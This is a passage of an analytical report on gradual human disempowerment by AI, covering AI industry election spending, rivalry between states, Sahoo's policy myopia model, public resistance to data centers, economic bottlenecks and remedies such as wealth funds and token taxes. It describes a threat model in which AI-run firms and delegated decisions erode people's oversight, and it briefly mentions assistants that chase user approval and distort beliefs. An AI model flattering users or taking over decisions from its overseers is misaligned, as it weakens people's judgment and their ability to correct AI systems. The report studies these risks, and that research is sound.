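Whether redistribution leaves people worse off depends on how much it weakens the economic loop and how much more it exposes their incomes to political losses. Suppose the economic and political loops each have a gain of 0.6, with transfers of 0.3 in each direction, for a combined gain of 0.9. If redistribution cuts the economic loop's gain to 0.3, the combined gain falls to about 0.79. If the transfer from political losses to incomes also doubled to 0.6, the combined gain would return to 0.9, and if that transfer rose above about 0.93, the decline would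 have no limit. Redistribution would therefore have to greatly increase people's exposure to political losses before it did more harm than good.

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the paper but doubts that people get their political influence from paying taxes. He mentions Mitt Romney's remark, during the 2012 US presidential campaign, about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. They could still vote, and Romney lost. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence comes more from their ability to strike, rebel or stop working if the government mistreated them. On this view, redistribution itself does little to reduce people's influence, because they had already lost most of it when their work stopped being necessary.

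The form of the payment probably also affects how much leverage people lose. Legislators have more leverage over recipients if they set the amount every year than if people own shares in AI companies, although owners still depend on courts to protect their shares.

Similar problems affect other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would reduce that danger, but then any AI influence on voters' beliefs would affect policy more directly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to govern but not strong enough to dominate society, to describe how AI could push a state too far in either direction. AI could help a state monitor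 and control its citizens, or make the state so weak by comparison that people stopped regarding it as legitimate. Only a fairly strong state could tax and redistribute AI profits, so this remedy for economic losses carries more risk of the state dominating society.

### Does AI money change policy?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies' wealth to link the economic and political loops. For that to happen, the companies have to spend some of that wealth on politics, the spending has to change policy, and the new policy has to let AI replace people faster.

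The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a good test of the first two steps. Two groups of political committees spent heavily on AI policy, and both got much of their money from people or companies in the industry. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter oversight. Half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before two of the races involving Leading the Future were decided.

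| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores' primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Many of the candidates Leading the Future supported were running in safe seats and would probably have won anyway, so its 85% success rate probably overstates its influence. Its most visible success was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Even that race is hard to interpret, because Public First, which supported Bores, spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

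The Bores campaign also caused problems for the industry. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. The employees could pressure him partly because the company still needs them, and the workers' loop would remove that kind of leverage.

Campaign spending was less successful in the general election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that a committee closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. By then, both AI groups had mostly stopped supporting candidates directly. They concentrated on primaries, where Leading the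 Future thought it could do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes a run of primary victories by candidates with such support in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, but one of the winners, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November.

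Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said members of Congress will be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit.

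The industry needs much less influence to block a law than its critics need to pass one. A federal bill must pass both the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to go forward, so 41 opponents can stop one. If donations persuade a few senators to weaken a bill or let it die, the industry gets what it wants without winning any close elections. Election results don't measure this influence, so they probably understate what the money achieves.

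The sums were also small for such a wealthy industry. The $54 million spent by Leading the Future is about 0.001% of the chipmaker Nvidia's $5 trillion market value in 2025. Future spending could be hundreds of times larger, though Musk's experience in Texas suggests that the returns diminish.

There is good evidence that AI wealth is being spent on politics, some evidence that the spending affects primaries, and little evidence that it has changed national policy. People also still decide how to spend the money. When Andreessen or Anthropic's leaders gain influence over Congress and voters lose it, influence moves from some people to others. Human influence as a whole would fall only if the new policies led to AI replacing more people, or if AI-run firms began making the donations themselves.

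### Rivalry between countries

Voters who want to slow AI down could win an election and still find their government unwilling to do it, because it fears falling behind another country. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the general mechanism in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that a new technology only makes a change possible, and that military and economic competition forces people to go through with it. A group can ignore the technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, and then it must adopt the technology or lose resources to the rival. The result can be bad for nearly everyone, as with Dafoe's example of farming, which probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

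MacInnes and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), an article in International Studies Quarterly. They argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, so a technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones. Kulveit and colleagues quote the article's claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

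For much of modern history, rivalry gave governments a reason to look after their citizens, because educated workers and motivated soldiers made a country stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that competition in general has been a major force for progress when it was free of coercion, but it discusses scenarios in which this reverses because economies and governments no longer need people. If an army of drones is stronger than an army of conscripts, rivalry rewards governments that spend on drones.

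Historical evidence suggests that rivalry between countries speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states and competition is therefore stronger. Changes in the concentration of power also tend to come before changes in adoption, as we would expect if rivalry is the cause. But a country can adopt railways or telephones without giving up control over its government, so this evidence supports only the part of the argument about adoption.

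The effect of rivalry on how states are organized is less consistent. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces larger, more centralized states in what it calls high-density systems, but larger and more decentralized empires in low-density ones. It also questions whether war makes rulers extract more from their people, because rulers who face rivals at home already try to collect as much as they can. By the same reasoning, a government might automate its police and civil service to strengthen its position even if it had no foreign enemies.

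Both the United States and China treat leadership in AI as a national goal. According to Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, the Trump administration promotes American AI abroad by offering other countries access to models and sometimes hardware, while China is building its own chip industry because it has limited access to American processors. But Perry World House also notes that the United States has no clear vision for using AI in its own bureaucracy. Rivalry is speeding up AI development much more visibly than it is removing people from government.

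Rivalry also strengthens the link between money and policy, because it gives the industry a popular argument. One of Leading the Future's first ads praised a Texas congressional candidate for promoting investment in American technology in the race to beat China, but never directly mentioned AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The same article cites a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

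Competition with China would exist even if Americans kept all of their influence, so by itself it is a steady outside pressure. It becomes part of a self-reinforcing loop if the public is holding the government back and each loss of public influence lets the government race faster. The survey's 80% figure suggests that the public would like to restrain the government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, a June 2026 interview with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, describes governments as caught between gaining an advantage over China, preventing a security catastrophe and reassuring an anxious public. If the public lost influence, governments would have less reason to reassure it.

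Governments could escape the pressure by agreeing to slow down together. Mowshowitz is pessimistic because he thinks limiting the use of AI would take far more coordination than pausing its development, which is already very difficult. Limits on use have to bind every company and agency that could gain by cheating, not just a few developers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a little more hope, suggesting that AI diplomats might find agreements between rivals that human negotiators would miss.

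### The policy myopia model

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* tries to model how these problems combine. Sahoo argues that governments neglect slow, serious problems in favor of dramatic ones, and that AI will make this worse by amplifying whatever attracts the most attention. Agencies then move their experts from prevention to emergencies. As they lose the expertise to question AI's recommendations, they delegate more decisions to it, and the AI continues to follow values that people chose years earlier and can no longer revise.

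The main equation describes an institution's capacity to challenge AI, *C*:

*C*(next year) = *C* × (1 − δ*D* − α*U*).

*D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates, and *U* is 1 if nobody uses the capacity that year and 0 if somebody does. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An agency that delegates half of its decisions and never challenges the AI loses 13% of its capacity every year, and has about 12% left after 15 years. In a second equation, institutions with less capacity delegate more, which creates the feedback.

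Nothing in the first equation can raise *C*. An agency in the model can't hire experts or train its staff, so its capacity can only stay the same or fall. If it permanently delegates half of its decisions, its capacity falls toward zero even if people use it every year and there is no feedback. Sahoo reports that recovery becomes infeasible after 8 to 50 years, depending on the rates chosen. The equation guarantees that endpoint for any positive rates and lasting delegation, so reaching it at different rates doesn't show that the result is robust, although Sahoo treats it as a sign that it is. The equation also can't produce the recovery Sahoo reports for his full set of reforms.

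Sahoo's evidence for the rates is poor. He cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that people lose 10% to 20% of their cognitive skill per month without practice. His source for the effects of privatizing British prisons is a book from 1989, three years before the first privately run prison opened there.

Sahoo also compares the model with US federal budgets. He reports that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to 52%. The percentages can't be right, because $150 billion was only around 5% of federal spending in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined, which would total about $175 billion in both years. AI had almost nothing to do with federal budgets for most of that period, so even if the dollar figures are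 correct, they show at most that money for prevention didn't return after a crisis. That is a reasonable concern about governments with or without AI. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget isn't enough evidence and that the rates are very uncertain.

The model has a more basic limitation as evidence that the loops strengthen one another. The paper's abstract describes simulations in which the mechanisms amplify each other across economic, political and cultural systems, but the equations contain a single capacity, with no separate economy, state or culture. The equations therefore leave out transfers between loops, and those transfers determine whether two declines that would each level off on their own can instead keep driving each other further.

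## Forces that slow or reverse the decline

Sahoo's model does not allow for recovery. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment in general have a similar flaw, because they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would hold it back. This report has already described two such balancing loops. Lower wages make it less profitable to replace people, and falling revenue from wage taxes gives governments a reason to tax AI. Jedlička focuses more on what people would do deliberately.

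### The charge of technological determinism

Jedlička examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper alongside a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, pile up until society collapses. He considers both accounts technologically deterministic. Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In a weaker form, society has some influence on technology, but technology is still the main driver of change. Jedlička prefers the historian Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The economist Dani Rodrik made a similar point in Mint in November 2026, writing that the uses of AI, unlike a terminal illness, are still ours to control.

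Jedlička criticizes both accounts for picturing society as a set of systems that influence one another. This leaves little room for groups that want different things and fight over them, so people end up as onlookers. He thinks people are unlikely to be disempowered smoothly, without at least attempting a serious revolt, because disruptive technology has often provoked organized resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be better at organizing, since many of them are highly skilled professionals.

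He describes several mechanisms that could send events down a different path:

| Mechanism | How it could change AI's course |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe. Depositors who think a bank is failing can make it fail, and a public that blames AI for layoffs may turn on AI whatever caused them |
| Mobilization | People who lose jobs or autonomy organize against AI, and people who make their living from it organize in its defense |
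| Path dependence | Early choices, such as whether developers publish their models, become hard to undo |
| Differences between countries | The EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so it spreads at different speeds |
| Psychology | Some people grow attached to AI companions, while others feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel |

These mechanisms lead to his idea of a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. That could happen before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment might then turn out to be wrong because it alarmed enough people into preventing it.

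Jedlička is right that we can't use a model without balancing loops to determine whether a decline would continue. But most of his mechanisms could either slow the decline or reinforce it. Path dependence would more likely lock in the decline than slow it, and people who love their AI companions might vote to protect them. He acknowledges that the outcome of a social conflict is hard to predict and that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. He doesn't estimate the strength of any mechanism. He also somewhat overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider public resistance and give reasons why it might fail.

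Differences between countries protect human influence less than they appear to, because a country that keeps people in charge must compete with rivals that don't. Dafoe describes this competitive pressure.

### Corrections that relied on leverage

Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably reply that when people corrected their institutions in the past, they could usually threaten to strike, riot, or refuse to fight. If AI removes those threats, past successes are weaker evidence about the future. Jedlička concedes that even the Luddites, whose employers needed workers, had little lasting direct effect. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier technological traps might not escape one set by an AI smarter than they are.

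A small invented model shows why this matters. Resistance needs a grievance, which grows as people lose influence, and it needs means, which shrink. Let *h* be people's remaining influence, from 0 to 1, and suppose that on a 100-point scale resistance wins back 20*h*(1 − *h*) points a year. It is strongest when people have lost half of their influence, and then it recovers 5 points a year. Meanwhile, outside pressure takes away a fixed number of points:

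| Points lost to outside pressure each year | Where influence settles, starting from 100 | Level below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 90 | 10 |
| 3.2 | 80 | 20 |
| 4.8 | 60 | 40 |
| More than 5 | It falls to zero | Any level |

When the pressure is 4.8 points a year, influence stops falling at 60, so resistance appears to be working. If the pressure then rises to 6 points a year, influence reaches zero in about 35 years. Resistance of this kind can hold for a long time and then fail after a fairly small change.

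In the model, people resist only after they have lost something. The social singularity would help most by letting people act on a prediction, while they still have all their leverage.

### Public resistance

In the United States, data centers have become the main target of public anger about AI. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states favored new limits or requirements for them in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and an opposition group cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimates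 that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, money had far less effect on these measures than it may have had in the primaries.

Polls also show majority resistance to data centers, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which six in ten adults said they wouldn't be comfortable with a new data center in their area, and an October poll in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed building them in their communities. An August poll by Heatmap put national opposition at 75%. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish worry about AI from worry about electricity bills.

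Ohio's Senate race suggests that being tied to data centers can hurt a candidate. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points in a state that Donald Trump had carried three times. But Democrats did well in many places that day for other reasons.

The ballot measures on data centers are milder than some of the coverage implied. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that at least six places voted for outright bans. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures*, describes other measures that restrict a facility's size or require public hearings. In the Midwest, the most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere last only 180 days. A much stricter measure in Kansas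 imposes a ten-year ban on the data centers that use the most water, and only another public vote can lift it.

So far, local opposition to data centers has had little effect on how much the industry builds. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoriums against project records and found that they were likely to delay only three projects. Those three total 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts of new American capacity due in 2027. A typical moratorium stops a town from accepting new applications but leaves existing approvals alone, and it may expire before the next project needs a permit. Some moratoriums don't cover the site at all. SpaceX plans to build in Brownsville, Texas, on land that the city had removed from its limits, so the city's moratorium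 doesn't apply. A Pennsylvania township's moratorium was more effective because it was adopted before the developer had filed for an exception, though the developer is still pursuing the project.

Other figures seem to conflict with SemiAnalysis's findings. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance as $68 billion in US* (2026) reports a second-quarter count of 45 projects and $68 billion. Both could be right. Data Center Watch includes every kind of local opposition and doesn't separate canceled projects from late ones, while SemiAnalysis asked whether a moratorium would change a data center's opening date. A company that loses a fight in one county may also build in the next. Archie Hall of The Economist,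 whom SemiAnalysis quotes, guesses that resistance affects where companies build data centers more than whether they build them.

Community opposition is only one cause of data center delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, but it also listed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry, disputes claims of delays on this scale. Its forecast of the capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

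State governments could have more effect than towns. As of August, 15 states had tried to pass data center moratoriums, according to BGR's *Why Are So Many US States Trying To Ban Data Centers?*, but only New York had succeeded, and Maine's governor had vetoed its attempt. Texas has since become more important. Its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data center projects. One law firm expects this pause to last until mid-December, and SemiAnalysis left it out of its total. Abbott then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium.

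Resistance to data centers has a big advantage over a strike because it doesn't depend on anybody's labor. A town whose residents had all lost their jobs could still refuse a building permit. But a higher level of government can overrule a town, and a data center that is already running needs no new permission. American data center capacity due in 2027 is more than double that of 2026, so a law that takes two years to pass would leave a great deal of AI in place. Limits on new sites may even help companies that already have data centers. According to National Law Review, existing facilities will probably face less competition and might be able to charge higher rents.

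It's also unclear how much of this anger is about human influence. Residents complain mostly about power, water, noise and land. A developer that paid for its own power plant might satisfy many of them, but its AI would still replace just as many office workers.

Strikes address that replacement more directly. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 and demanded rules on how studios use AI, and dockworkers and video game performers won limits on automation and AI in 2025. Strikes work within months, much faster than most laws, but they are also the first of these forces to weaken, because an employer who no longer needs the strikers can wait them out.

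### Tasks that hold the economy back

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", essential tasks that still need people, will slow both automation and growth for decades.

Suppose a report takes three hours of analysis, which AI could do, and six hours of interviews, which it couldn't. If AI did the analysis instantly and at no cost, each report would still take six hours instead of nine, so output would rise by only half.

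Jones and Tonetti's formula generalizes this. Let *s* be the share of the economy's costs that goes to the automated tasks, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. (This differs from the elasticity between capital and labor discussed earlier.) If machines become infinitely productive at the automated tasks and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

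(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The report example corresponds to *s* = 1/3 and σ = 0.5. For the whole economy, the formula gives the following increases in output:

| σ | Automating all software (2% of output) | Automating half of all paid work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) to 0.3 in their simulations. With that value, even infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would raise output to only about 3.6 times its original level. The result is very sensitive to σ, though, and at σ = 1 the gain is infinite.

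They also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

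Labor's long-run share of income depends on whether some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, labor's share eventually rises to 100%, because machine output becomes so plentiful that human work is the only scarce thing left. If machines can eventually do everything, labor's share falls to zero. This fits Korinek and Suh's condition for scarce labor, which would eventually be met if machines kept improving. But in the simulation based on the past 70 years, the two futures look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures which one was coming.

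The simulations rest on a preliminary draft and some uncertain measurements. For example, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they themselves call heroic. The idea that bottlenecks limit growth is much more reliable than any of the dates.

The bottlenecks may not be human. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that after 2030 they will mostly be things like energy. Some work may resist automation for longer, such as caring for people with dementia, but the blog's author doubts that Elon Musk's companies need it to expand. This is a serious objection to treating weak links as a protection for human influence. Jones and Tonetti's examples of weak links include running a kindergarten and playing professional sports. In their model every task is essential to output, but a group of AI-run firms that traded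 mainly with one another, as in Critch and Russell's production web, could grow without kindergartens or professional sports. People who did such work would have very little leverage over the AI economy, though they would have leverage over other people.

Weak links have two advantages over protest as a brake on the decline. They act immediately, because a missing step stops a process whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, and they don't weaken when people lose votes or savings, though they do weaken as AI improves. Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may also make some risks arrive sooner. Large gains have to wait until AI can do nearly everything, but someone could use an AI that excelled only at software to attack a single vital link, such as the financial system.

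### Institutions that change slowly

There can also be a long delay between AI becoming able to do a job and people letting it do that job. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay in Normal Tech, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But even if it discovers a drug in a week, for example, clinical trials will still take years.

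They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work doesn't contradict this, because it concerns well-specified tasks. The gap may not last, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

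Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They found that where mistakes are dangerous, organizations were adopting AI decades after its invention. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, because a widely known tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

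Slow adoption doesn't lower a loop's gain, so a runaway loop would still run away, but more slowly. That gives balancing loops more time to work. With a gain of 0.9, for example, a loss of 1 point grows to nearly 4.7 points in five years if each pass through the loop takes one year, but only to 1.9 points if each pass takes five.

This brake probably weakens as AI replaces people, because much of the delay comes from people who have to learn a new system, approve it or agree on who is responsible for it. An agency that had already automated those people's jobs could adopt the next system much faster, and a new AI-run firm might have no old routines to change. Reform could weaken it too. Kapoor and his co-authors want institutions to change, and they ask how to make drug testing faster. Faster testing could save many lives, but each such reform also removes some of the delay that gives people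 time to object.

### AI that serves its users well

If AI developers succeed in giving every person an assistant that faithfully pursues that person's interests, these assistants could warn people that they are losing influence, represent them in dealings with companies and agencies, and help them organize with others. 80,000 Hours cites this kind of help as one of its reasons for doubting that gradual disempowerment will happen.

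AI's help with organizing could be important. A new fee might cost 100,000 people $50 each. The company that collects it would gain $5 million and could afford lawyers, while no customer would spend a week fighting over $50. If an AI could do each person's share of the work for $1, the customers could mount a campaign for $100,000. The company would have AI too, but it could already afford to defend itself, so the customers would gain more.

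But an economy can drift away from what people want even if every AI gives honest, competent advice. Suppose 100 firms could each save $10 million by replacing their staff. The dismissed workers were also customers, so each firm's decision costs the 100 firms a total of $15 million in lost sales, or $150,000 apiece. An honest AI would advise each owner to replace her staff, because doing so leaves her firm $9.85 million better off whatever the other firms do. If all 100 owners do this, each firm saves $10 million but loses $15 million in sales. Even if the AI explained this to each owner beforehand, replacing her staff would still be the best choice for her firm.

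Better bargaining could solve this in principle. The owners' AIs might negotiate a deal in which every firm keeps its staff as long as the others do, which would leave each owner $5 million better off than if all 100 had switched. Any owner could still gain $9.85 million by breaking the deal, so somebody has to enforce it. If the government does, the outcome again depends on whether it has a reason to protect people. The workers can't take part in the negotiation unless they have something to offer or withhold.

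Faithful service is also hard to define. Sharma and colleagues found that people often like conversations that risk distorting their beliefs. An assistant that aimed for its user's approval could therefore weaken her judgment, but one that protected her judgment might lose her to a more agreeable competitor. Rodrik compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which improve people's abilities now and harm them later. The comparison also fits competition between users, since an athlete whose rivals are doping may have to dope or lose.

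Of these forces, AI that faithfully serves its users could act the fastest. An assistant could warn millions of people on the same day that a new law would take away their say over something. Its advice needn't get worse as people lose influence, provided that they can still afford the assistant and no company or government controls what it tells them. But they would become less able to act on its advice, because an accurate warning is of little use to people who have no jobs to strike from, no shares to vote and no officials who need their support.

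## Where the loops could be interrupted

A law could return some leverage to people who have lost it, for example by giving them voting shares or by making AI companies ask for public consent. Weakening one link can be enough to help, because the gain of a simple loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a loop has a gain of 0.8, it turns 1 point of loss into a total of 5. Halving any one link cuts the gain to 0.4 and the total loss to about 1.7. Governments can therefore look for the link that is easiest to weaken. It also matters whether one country or company can act alone, and whether delay makes the job harder.

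### Shared ownership

A public wealth fund holds investments for a whole population. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, the fund can pay some of it back to the population, so that people who lose their wages still have enough to live on.

Alaska has the best-known example. Its Permanent Fund, which voters approved in 1976, saves at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and has paid residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982. Alaskans are attached to the fund, and in 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of its earnings on the state budget. But after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which depends on the state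 budget and was $1,000 in 2025.

Norway's fund pays for public services instead of sending checks. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at company meetings, but its holdings are spread so widely that it has little influence over any one company. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, which shareholders approved with more than 75% of the vote. The fund's influence is also in the hands of its managers and the politicians who oversee them, so citizens have a say only through elections.

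Owning shares in their own names would give people more direct power, provided they kept them. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few investors ended up with much of the industry. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also take away an owner's simplest way to punish a badly run company.

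A very different proposal would give people leverage without any income. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold public charters that expire after ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and companies would have to bargain with their workers. The union's seat would matter less as a company's staff shrank, but the charter would still bind the company, because even one with no employees would need permission to operate. The plan is a framework that hasn't been introduced as a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

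| Arrangement | What people receive | What they could withhold | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from taxes | Cash | Their votes in elections | The legislature cuts the budget |
| A fund like Alaska's | Cash | Their votes in elections | The legislature cuts the dividend |
| A fund like Norway's | Public services | Their votes in elections | Parliament changes the fund's rules |
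| Shares in their own names | Dividends | Votes at company meetings, and their savings | They sell, or the state seizes the shares |
| Renewable charters | No money | A company's permission to operate | Congress renews every charter automatically |

The upper three arrangements mostly restore income. They could even weaken people's position if they persuaded voters that nothing else was needed.

A country can set up a fund without waiting for anyone else, even if it has no AI companies of its own, because it can buy shares in foreign companies such as Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Buying 5% of a company worth $1 trillion costs $50 billion, and the same stake costs $200 billion if the company's value reaches $4 trillion first. That possible rise is a weak reason to hurry, since today's share price already includes the growth that investors expect. The political reason is stronger,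 because a government that wants companies to hand over shares, or wants to tax them to buy some, will face richer opponents later.

### Token taxes

AI companies bill many customers by the token, a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing each sale. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the country where the customer was, wherever the company ran its model.

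This would suit countries that can't tax AI companies' profits. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that Google pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. A country that raised its own tax on profits would probably drive those profits offshore. The international agreement that was supposed to prevent this has also weakened. The 15% minimum tax, which Ireland accepted in 2021, will go ahead but won't cover American multinationals, and a companion plan to let countries tax profits from local customers has stalled.

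Even that plan would have raised little. If an AI company had $100 billion in revenue, a tenth of it from France, and $40 billion in profit, the plan would set aside a quarter of the profit above a 10% margin, or $7.5 billion, and let France tax a tenth of that. At France's 25% rate, the tax would raise about $190 million. A 10% token tax on half of the French sales would raise $500 million, though French users would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

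The tax would be hard to enforce. A company could report too few tokens, or serve a cheaper model than it declared. Irwin, Wu and Barez want cloud providers to check the token counts from outside. If that fails, they want tax offices to charge a standard rate for each type of model. They concede that researchers haven't yet solved either problem, so for now an auditor would need access to the model's internal workings. Companies that run freely available models on their own machines might escape the tax unless governments kept a register of advanced chips.

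ITIF, a technology think tank that doubts labor's share of income will collapse, opposes a token tax. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, it argues that the tax penalizes firms for becoming more productive and falls hardest on small businesses, which are least able to absorb the cost. It prefers broader consumption taxes and help for workers who have to change jobs.

That objection is strong against a tax on business use, but Irwin, Wu and Barez exempt business use and would tax only final consumers. The exemption answers much of ITIF's complaint but undermines one of the tax's main purposes, which is to stop tax systems from favoring AI over human workers. A firm that replaced its call center with AI would pay no token tax. Covering such firms might not change much either. If $20,000 of AI replaces a worker who costs $60,000, the tax would have to reach 200% to remove the firm's $40,000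 saving. A 10% tax would reduce the saving to $38,000.

A token tax targets the revenue link in the fiscal loop but does little to interrupt the workers' loop. It provides income but no leverage, and it gives the government a reason to want people to use more AI. Its advocates say that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. That timing makes sense if the fiscal loop is real, but the advocates overstate the parallel with oil states when they claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

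### Keeping people in the decision

Rules can also limit delegation directly. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum number of human decision-makers in areas such as military operations, critical infrastructure and democratic government. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets such a minimum for some AI systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

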